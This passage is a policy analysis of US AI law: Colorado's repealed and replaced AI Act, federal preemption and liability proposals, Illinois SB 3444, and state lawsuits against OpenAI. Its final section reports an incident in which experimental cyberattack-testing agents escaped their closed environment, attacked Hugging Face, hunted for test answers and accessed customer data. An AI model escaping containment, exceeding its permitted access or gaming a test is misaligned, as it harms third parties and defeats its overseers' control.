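Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had been an internet entrepreneur in the 1990s, signed the bill "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. His administration had wanted a task force instead. He called the law a "complex compliance regime" in a letter to legislators, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). In the letter, he urged industry leaders and others to fine-tune the law before it took effect and make sure that it "does not hamper development and expansion of new technologies in Colorado". He also objected to states regulating AI one by one, and hoped the law would push Congress to act.

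The bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, on identical bills that other states could copy. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto Connecticut's version, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Rodriguez went ahead with Colorado's bill anyway. The situation resembles the version of the two-state example in which the harm is 6 and each state does best by matching its neighbour.

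Companies were supposed to comply from February 2026. Legislators tried repeatedly to amend the law before then, including in a special session, but agreed only to postpone it to 30 June 2026.

### xAI sues and the state stands down

On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the law. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that building an AI model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists further claims that the law was too vague, denied equal protection and unlawfully regulated companies outside Colorado.

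The US Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. It had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend enforcement, which was due to begin in June. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. The order bars the state from investigating or penalising any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. It didn't decide any of the constitutional claims. It may not have changed much, because Weiser had already promised not to enforce the act until the legislature had finished and he had written rules, which he hadn't begun to do, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

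### The two laws compared

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Senate had passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The votes on the original act in 2024 were 28 to 7 and 41 to 22. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

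| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk programme, impact assessments, yearly checks | Deployers | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Public statement about systems and how the company manages their risks | Developers and deployers | None |
| Documents for deployers | Yes, including material for impact assessments | Yes, on intended uses, training data and known limits |
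| Telling people that AI is involved | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Letting people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of a refusal | If technically feasible | As far as commercially reasonable |
| Who can enforce | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after a 60-day chance to fix the problem (until 2030) |

The landlord in the example no longer has to check whether the software discriminates, or tell anyone if it does. Within 30 days of a refusal, the landlord must explain in plain language what part the software played, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider. These rights could help someone whom the software has confused with a bad tenant. They won't reveal the gap between 60 and 40 per cent, because each applicant learns about only one decision.

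The new law avoids the EU directive's loophole for decisions in which AI only gives advice. It applies whenever the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, and the person who reviews a refusal may not simply defer to the software.

The new law also covers private lawsuits in more detail than the old one did, though it creates no new right to sue. An applicant can still bring a claim under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) divides fault between the developer and the deployer. If a court awards the applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 40 per cent at fault, the developer owes $40,000 and the landlord who deployed the software owes $60,000. The developer owes nothing under these provisions if the landlord used the software in a way the developer never intended, advertised or agreed to.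 A contract that made the landlord pay the developer's share would be void, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

This part of the law could put more pressure on developers than the old duty of care, which depended on the attorney general to enforce it. But the applicant has to suspect discrimination before suing, and the old law's checks and reports were the most likely way to discover it.

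### What brought the law down

The lawsuit came too late to explain the decision to replace the law. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the law and set up a working group soon afterwards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The group had a draft bill by March 2026, a month before xAI sued. That draft, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), has nearly the same title as the final law. The suit may have helped legislators reach an agreement in two weeks after they had failed to reach one for two years. But the court's order had removed the June deadline, so they could have waited for a ruling.

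Federal pressure is harder to rule out, because President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws in December 2025, before the working group finished its draft. If Colorado hoped to placate the federal government, it had limited success. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out the repealed law.

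Cost was a separate complaint. In 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Polis that the bill could keep small businesses from using AI tools that help them compete with larger ones. The bill's exemption for small businesses weakens this argument, but a firm just above the threshold would still have faced the assessments and yearly checks. Public bodies in education had similar concerns, and the new law lets schools and universities use their existing procedures for student records instead of setting up new ones.

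The new law dropped both the duty of care, which xAI had said would force it to redesign its models, and the assessments, which had drawn complaints about paperwork, so its content doesn't show which complaint mattered most. Governor Polis's views seem the best overall explanation for the changes, since he held them before the suit and the federal campaign and could veto whatever the legislature passed. His views were partly about investment, but he also disliked state-by-state regulation in principle, so he might have wanted changes even if no company had objected.

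### Would companies have left?

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis in 2024 that the law would discourage developers from doing business in the state. It pointed out that people could appeal any decision they disliked, because they wouldn't know whether discrimination was behind it. Other industry groups feared that entrepreneurs would start or expand their companies elsewhere. Neither The Colorado Sun nor The Sum & Substance, which reported these warnings, named a company that planned to leave or a project that had gone to another state. The U.S. Chamber cited an estimate that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of Colorado's law.

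The law covered anyone doing business in Colorado, so a developer couldn't have escaped it by moving from Denver to Salt Lake City. The developer would have had to stop selling to Colorado's employers, banks and landlords. xAI's complaint about the regulation of outside companies is based on the law's reach beyond the state.

A developer can make that threat more believably to Colorado than to California, since fewer than one American in fifty lives in Colorado. A company with customers in every state could give up the Colorado ones without losing much. The state would then have lost access to some software, a real harm but a different one from losing offices and jobs. A new Denver company whose first customers were all local would have had more reason to worry, because it couldn't survive without them.

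Not all companies wanted the law repealed. Workday, which sells hiring software and so had a lot at stake, congratulated Polis on signing it and hoped other states would adopt the same approach, though it too wanted improvements.

Comparing investment before and after 2024 wouldn't establish whether the law deterred companies, because the state never enforced it. Companies could react only to the prospect of enforcement, and Polis had been telling them since the day he signed the law that it would change.

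Connecticut, which had once abandoned AI regulation, has since passed its own AI law despite Colorado's retreat. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the law's first provisions took effect on 1 October 2026, and one of them prevents employers from using an automated system as a defence against a discrimination claim.

### The argument over the new rules

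Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, defended the change by calling the first one "pretty aggressive" and saying he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time (CBS News, 2026). The case for the new law is that its duties are simple enough for companies to carry out, and that a person refused a loan may benefit more from an explanation and a review of the decision than from an assessment in the lender's files. The near-unanimous votes also make it less likely that the next legislature will repeal it.

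The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay commented together on Weiser's draft rules in October 2026. They called the rules a positive step but warned that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the U.S. Chamber for at least a year between the final rules and the start of companies' duties. Weiser had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that such a promise doesn't bind anyone later, and that the state hasn't published an estimate of what the rules will cost businesses.

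Keeping the promise may soon fall to Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, whom voters elected in November to succeed Weiser. Each violation can cost a company up to $20,000, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. But the legislature gave the attorney general's department just $46,190 for the first year of the new law, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

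Griswold may also have to wait before using that power. The April court order covers any replacement passed in the same session, and xAI had until 11 June to file a new request for an injunction. Mills reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

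## Proposals in Congress and Illinois to shield AI developers from lawsuits

Congress could override every state's AI laws, whereas Colorado narrowed only its own. A company couldn't escape a federal law by moving from California to Texas, so fear of losing investment to another state is a poor reason for Congress to be lenient. Supporters of federal limits on state AI laws have mostly argued that differing state rules would slow American companies down and cause the country to lose its lead in AI.

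A federal law can override state regulations without stopping lawsuits. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to imitate a grandson's voice and steals $50,000 from a retired teacher in Ohio. The teacher sues the developer for negligence, arguing that it left out safeguards against voice fraud. If Congress overrode an Ohio rule requiring developers to publish safety plans, the teacher could still sue.

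### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (quoted in Hung, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to get a version through the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed and was calling for a moratorium again by September.

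A Senate Commerce Committee document warned that the moratorium would block lawsuits by people AI had injured, defrauded or discriminated against, including wrongful death cases. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reads the moratorium more narrowly, as covering state AI laws but not laws that apply to everyone. On that reading, the teacher could still have sued for negligence, but not under an Ohio statute written for AI.

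The moratorium would have replaced the state laws with almost nothing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Congress has usually put a federal rule in place of the state laws it preempts, and the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't forbid states to legislate in a field without regulating the companies itself. The moratorium might therefore have failed in court even if the Senate had passed it.

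In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Trump supported them, claiming that AI investment had made the American economy the "hottest" in the world, as Alvarez (2025) recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. This attempt failed too.

On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order with the stated aim of protecting America's "global AI dominance". The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

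An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one had no direct effect on lawsuits. Only the Justice Department met the order's March deadline, as Jung (2026) notes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In July the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The order's threat to states' broadband money may have been more effective, because it gives a state a reason to hold back on AI laws even if no AI company would leave.

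### A shield when other people misuse a model

The White House came closest to proposing a limit on lawsuits in March 2026, when it published a framework for a federal AI law. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists the state laws the White House asked Congress to override, including those that regulate AI development and those that "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

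The teacher's suit seems to fit that description, because the thief is a third party. But the framework would also let states enforce general laws against developers, including laws to prevent fraud. The law firm Proskauer thinks the limits of the shield are unclear. It compares the proposal to Section 230, the federal law under which a website generally isn't liable for what its users post.

There is a reasonable argument for such a shield, since a ladder manufacturer doesn't pay when a burglar uses its ladder, and a developer can't foresee everything that millions of people will do with a model. But unlike a ladder manufacturer, a developer can watch for misuse and refuse requests long after it has released its product. A complete shield would remove much of its financial reason to do so.

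Preserving general laws may also protect victims less than it appears to. Just Security reports that in pending suits over suicides and violence, chatbot developers argue that product liability law doesn't apply because a chatbot is a service, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use one for therapy. If judges agree, a state legislature would normally respond by changing the law. But a statute that made chatbot developers liable would be specific to AI, so a federal law that spared only general laws could override it.

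The technology industry praised the framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Not all Republicans agreed with it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had just released a draft bill that would give people a limited right to sue.

### The Great American AI Act and its narrower successor

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. They could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

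The draft would still allow most lawsuits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the draft preserves remedies under the common law (law made through judges' decisions), including product liability claims. But the draft could weaken some suits by removing state safety rules whose breach would have helped to prove negligence. Federal rules would replace the state rules on catastrophic risk, but no binding rule would replace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

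Obernolte and Trahan argued for the bill on grounds of national advantage, not the risk that a company might leave. Obernolte said it would help the United States continue "to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would meet the dangers "without smothering American innovation", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The preemption clause drew opposition from both parties. More than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Bullock objected that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating",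 so nobody could be sure which state laws would survive.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas, all related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Those penalties wouldn't compensate victims, who would still have to bring their own suits.

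The table applies each proposal to the teacher's claim and to a claim under a state law about how developers build their models.

| Proposal | The teacher's negligence suit | A suit under a state law on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Probably survives | Impossible for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Survives | Survives unless a court strikes down the state law |
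| White House framework, March 2026 | Uncertain | Impossible |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Survives | Impossible for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Survives | Survives unless the law covers one of the three areas |

### Congress turns towards liability

Support for liability grew after the summer, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. In September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The bill would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz, who had led the attempt to pass the moratorium, was one of the three senators running the talks. The draft would still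 override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the duty or only the government could enforce it.

On 30 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He argued that AI models are products and that their makers should be responsible if they build a model recklessly and an agent then shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

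Hawley had described the bill as covering reckless design and deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. If an AI agent damaged a bank's systems, the bank might therefore do better under ordinary state negligence law, provided the court agreed that the developer owed it a duty of care. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing state law could handle many such cases but urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

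Most of the other Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. Trump called them "morally binding", but a moral obligation doesn't give victims a right to sue.

On 7 October, Trahan went further than the preemption bills with a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties need this help more than customers do, because they have no contract with the developer.

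By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, were also arguing that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The March framework mainly concerned people who misuse a model, while the October debate was about models that cause harm nobody asked for, so this isn't a complete reversal. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak to hold anyone responsible for what an AI agent does, and there are few precedents for dividing blame between a developer and a user. Relying on existing law would therefore avoid new regulation without necessarily making developers pay for the harm.

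### After the November election

Congress has passed none of these proposals. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). State liability law still applies to AI developers as it did before the moratorium vote.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption" in a new summary of the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt state laws weaker than the federal one but keep more protective ones in force. That would be nearly the opposite of what the White House asked for in March. Trump can veto such a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

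Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Investors apparently expect Democratic control to hurt technology companies. But the new Congress will influence data centre construction and many other matters besides liability, and a fall in share prices doesn't show that companies will build abroad.

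### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have given AI developers their strongest protection against lawsuits over the worst disasters. It covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, including cases where an AI model helped someone create a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The bill applied to models trained using more than $100 million worth of computing.

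A developer would have owed nothing for a critical harm if it met two conditions:

1. It hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website.

Munis (2026) points out in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plan. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter under the law on highly dangerous activities. That law tends to impose strict liability, while this bill would have excused even proven carelessness.

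The table illustrates the strange effect the thresholds would have had for a careless developer that causes serious injuries worth $1 million per person. It compares what the developer would owe under ordinary negligence law, under a hypothetical liability cap of $50 million, and under the bill.

| People seriously injured | Negligence | Negligence with a $50 million cap | Senate Bill 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
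| 40 | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| 99 | $99 million | $50 million | $99 million |
| 100 | $100 million | $50 million | $0 |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $50 million | $0 |

Unlike a cap, the bill could have let a company pay less for hurting more people, because the hundredth injury would have cancelled the other 99 claims.

This would also have weakened the incentive to prevent disasters. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and lowers the chance of the 1,000-person accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Under ordinary negligence law, the test would reduce a careless developer's expected liability by $10 million if the developer were large enough to pay the damages, so it would be worth buying. Under the bill, the test would not reduce the developer's liability, and the developer would have to justify the expense on other grounds, such as protecting its reputation.

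Supporters of a shield argue that no developer can insure against an unlimited risk. American nuclear operators had to buy insurance and pay into a common pool in exchange for a cap on their liability. The Illinois bill would have required AI developers only to publish documents, and victims of a nuclear-scale accident would have had no fund to claim from.

OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. It also hoped that state laws would "inform a national framework" that kept the United States in the lead. It didn't argue that Illinois would gain offices or jobs. Under the place-of-harm rule, the shield would have applied mainly to injuries in Illinois, where fewer than one in 25 Americans live. OpenAI wouldn't have had to move there to be protected. The bill was probably more useful to OpenAI as a model for Congress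 and other states than as protection in Illinois.

OpenAI's support for a shield was a change of strategy, as it had previously concentrated on opposing bills that could make developers liable, according to a Wired article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that wants stricter rules, said that 90 per cent of the Illinois residents it had polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll needs some caution because a campaign group ran it, and particularly because the question didn't mention the exemption's conditions, but the majority is very large.

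Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival, Senate Bill 3261, which would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 people. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic competes with OpenAI partly on its reputation for safety, so it had a commercial reason to take this side. Its opposition still shows that not every leading developer thinks it needs a shield to stay in business.

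Illinois instead enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. Bullock worries that auditors will compete by being lenient, because the companies they audit choose and pay them. Bullock thinks only the threat of a lawsuit after an accident would discourage a developer from hiring an auditor who approves everything. Senate Bill 3444 would have blocked most such lawsuits over the largest accidents.

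### The case for one national rule

Bullock, who opposed the Great American AI Act as written, also makes the best case for a federal system. The federal government has far more technical staff and experience than any state, and it needs time to build expertise before a crisis. California's disclosure law shows the weakness of relying on states, because xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones document and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Under the federal draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for such documents and license the auditors.

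A second argument is that one state's rules can burden people in other states. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House hearing that Congress should stop AI rules in one state from reaching into others (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's rules may determine how models work everywhere. McConnell's worry that states will be too generous to their own injured residents also applies, since most leading developers are in California.

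In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, adds that special liability rules for AI favour large companies over start-ups and non-profits. Lyons would rely instead on the law that applies to everyone else.

These are good reasons for a federal standard on how developers test and document their most powerful models, but weaker reasons for limiting lawsuits. American manufacturers have long sold the same product under fifty different liability laws, and courts can award damages without dictating how a company redesigns its product. If states did become too generous to their own residents, Congress could pass a single liability rule for AI that compensates victims fairly, whereas a shield would eliminate their awards entirely.

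Floor preemption would raise standards in lenient states, but developers would still face any stricter laws that other states passed. Only a federal ceiling would give companies one set of rules, but it would also prevent states from correcting Congress's mistakes. The three-year limit on preemption in the Great American AI Act was a sensible compromise because Congress would have had to defend its rules or lose the preemption.

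### Lobbying as a rival explanation

Governments may protect AI companies because the companies ask them to, whether or not anyone fears losing investment. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many state bills on chatbot safety. States had already enacted some of them in 2026, with wording that exempts most of the popular chatbots. Bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed a 2025 California law that consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry.

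The industry has a lot at stake. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, settled several in January 2026, including one with the family of a Colorado girl who had died by suicide. Her mother has since pressed legislators for stricter rules, and bereaved parents can be persuasive, though there are few of them.

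Fear of lost investment explains these exemptions poorly, because Google couldn't avoid Oregon's chatbot rules by leaving the state. However, Google has large data centres in Oregon and Iowa, and legislators there may want to stay on good terms with it. Lobbyists can also use the investment argument, which makes it hard to separate the influence of lobbying from the fear of losing investment.

Lobbying explains the federal proposals less completely. The industry praised the White House framework, and the framework's protection from liability for third-party misuse is the kind developers would ask for. But Trump and many Republicans also oppose regulation on principle, and they had talked about American dominance in AI since the start of his second term. Lobbyists also failed to save the moratorium in the Senate, and OpenAI and Anthropic wanted different things in Illinois.

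The evidence for lobbying is strongest where a bill's details match one company's needs, as with the chatbot exemptions and Senate Bill 3444. OpenAI's support for that bill also suggests that developers don't expect to escape liability by moving. A company that could avoid Illinois's injury law by staying out of Illinois would have had much less reason to ask the state to change it.

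## California and Florida sue OpenAI

California has more to lose by suing OpenAI than any other state does, because the company is based in San Francisco. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have let the attorney general sue developers for large sums over dangerous models. A year later he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53. But on 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under laws much older than either bill. Florida and eight other states had already sued the company.

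### What Newsom vetoed and what he signed

Both bills dealt with catastrophes involving the most powerful models, and both left enforcement mainly to the attorney general.

| | Senate Bill 1047 (vetoed) | Senate Bill 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid a catastrophe | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents |
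| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Could the state also seek damages? | Yes | No |

Under the vetoed bill, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation, not counting damages. The law Newsom signed caps that penalty at $1 million.

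Newsom opened his veto letter, the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that it would have covered a large model doing trivial tasks and missed a small one making critical decisions, which he thought might give the public a "false sense of security". GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reports that he also worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

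Businesses were blunter about what California might lose. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said after the veto that the bill would have put California's position as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk". The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, was largely right when he replied to OpenAI that its argument made no sense, because the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

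When Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, he said it protected communities while letting the AI industry thrive. The bill's penalties are probably too small to test that claim.

### The deal that kept OpenAI in California

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if opposition there blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

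OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up a business that limited investors' profits. OpenAI then wanted to remove the limit, and the Japanese company SoftBank had made half of a $40 billion investment conditional on the change, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have special powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI, as the Associated Press' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) explains.

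Bonta agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the restructuring. In return, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the business's directors, and its safety committee kept the power to block model releases. Bonta said he had also secured OpenAI's commitment to stay in California. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had told Bonta the company wouldn't threaten to leave if the state sued.

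Leaving would probably have gained OpenAI little. California could have claimed continuing authority over the charitable assets the nonprofit had built up there, and Delaware would still have had a say. The reports may have made Bonta more accommodating, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Critics thought he had settled for too little. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

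### Florida's suit over harm to users

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and named Altman personally as a defendant. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI and Altman marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company.

The complaint describes several deaths. A Texas teenager died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine two drugs. The gunman who killed two people at Florida State University that year had allegedly asked ChatGPT about his weapon and when the student union was busiest. Florida also says the free version of ChatGPT doesn't check users' ages and that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

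The state makes ten claims, which fall into five groups.

| Claim | What Florida has to show | What it seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair and deceptive practices (four claims) | OpenAI misled consumers or treated them unfairly | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation, damages and court orders |
| Negligence and gross negligence | Carelessness caused harm | Damages |
| Strict product liability (two claims) | A defective design or missing warnings caused harm | Damages |
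| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI made false claims about teenagers' safety, and people relied on them | Damages |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct harms public health or safety | Court orders and money |

The first group of claims looks easiest to prove. To win penalties for deception, Florida has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It doesn't have to show that the Florida State shooting would not have happened without a chatbot, which would be very difficult.

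The strict liability claims depend first on whether ChatGPT is a product, which chatbot developers have disputed in other cases. Florida argues that ChatGPT's design is defective under two tests. A design fails the first test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and Florida argues that nobody expects a chatbot to suggest self-harm. A design fails the second if its risks outweigh its benefits, and Florida says OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot, for instance by following its own scientists' advice on testing. If either argument succeeds, OpenAI could owe damages even if it took reasonable care.

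OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the suit, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Florida had separately opened a criminal investigation over the university shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

OpenAI couldn't have avoided this suit by moving. Florida argues that its courts have authority over the company because ChatGPT has millions of users and earns millions of dollars in the state. That reasoning doesn't depend on OpenAI having an office there. The suit fits McConnell's argument that a state has little to lose by being hard on an out-of-state company.

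### Eight more states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated and used the same outside lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents.

Attorneys general had recently used similar consumer protection claims against Meta, which agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The settlement gave other states a good reason to copy the approach. Republicans hold the attorney general's office in seven of the eight states (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), so Republicans as well as Democrats are willing to sue AI companies.

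OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted states to adopt policies for the whole industry. In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents running on those models were supposed to stay inside a closed research environment, but hundreds reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

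The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models, data or applications. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

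A coalition of 15 states then wrote to OpenAI, demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the states thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

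A letter puts a company on notice of a possible suit but doesn't oblige it to do anything. Six of the 15 states have now sued OpenAI, although Florida did so before the break-in. Iowa's October suit includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of agents, an issue California took to court a month later. Texas hosts OpenAI's first Stargate data centre, which evidently didn't stop its attorney general from signing the letter, though the state hasn't joined the suits.

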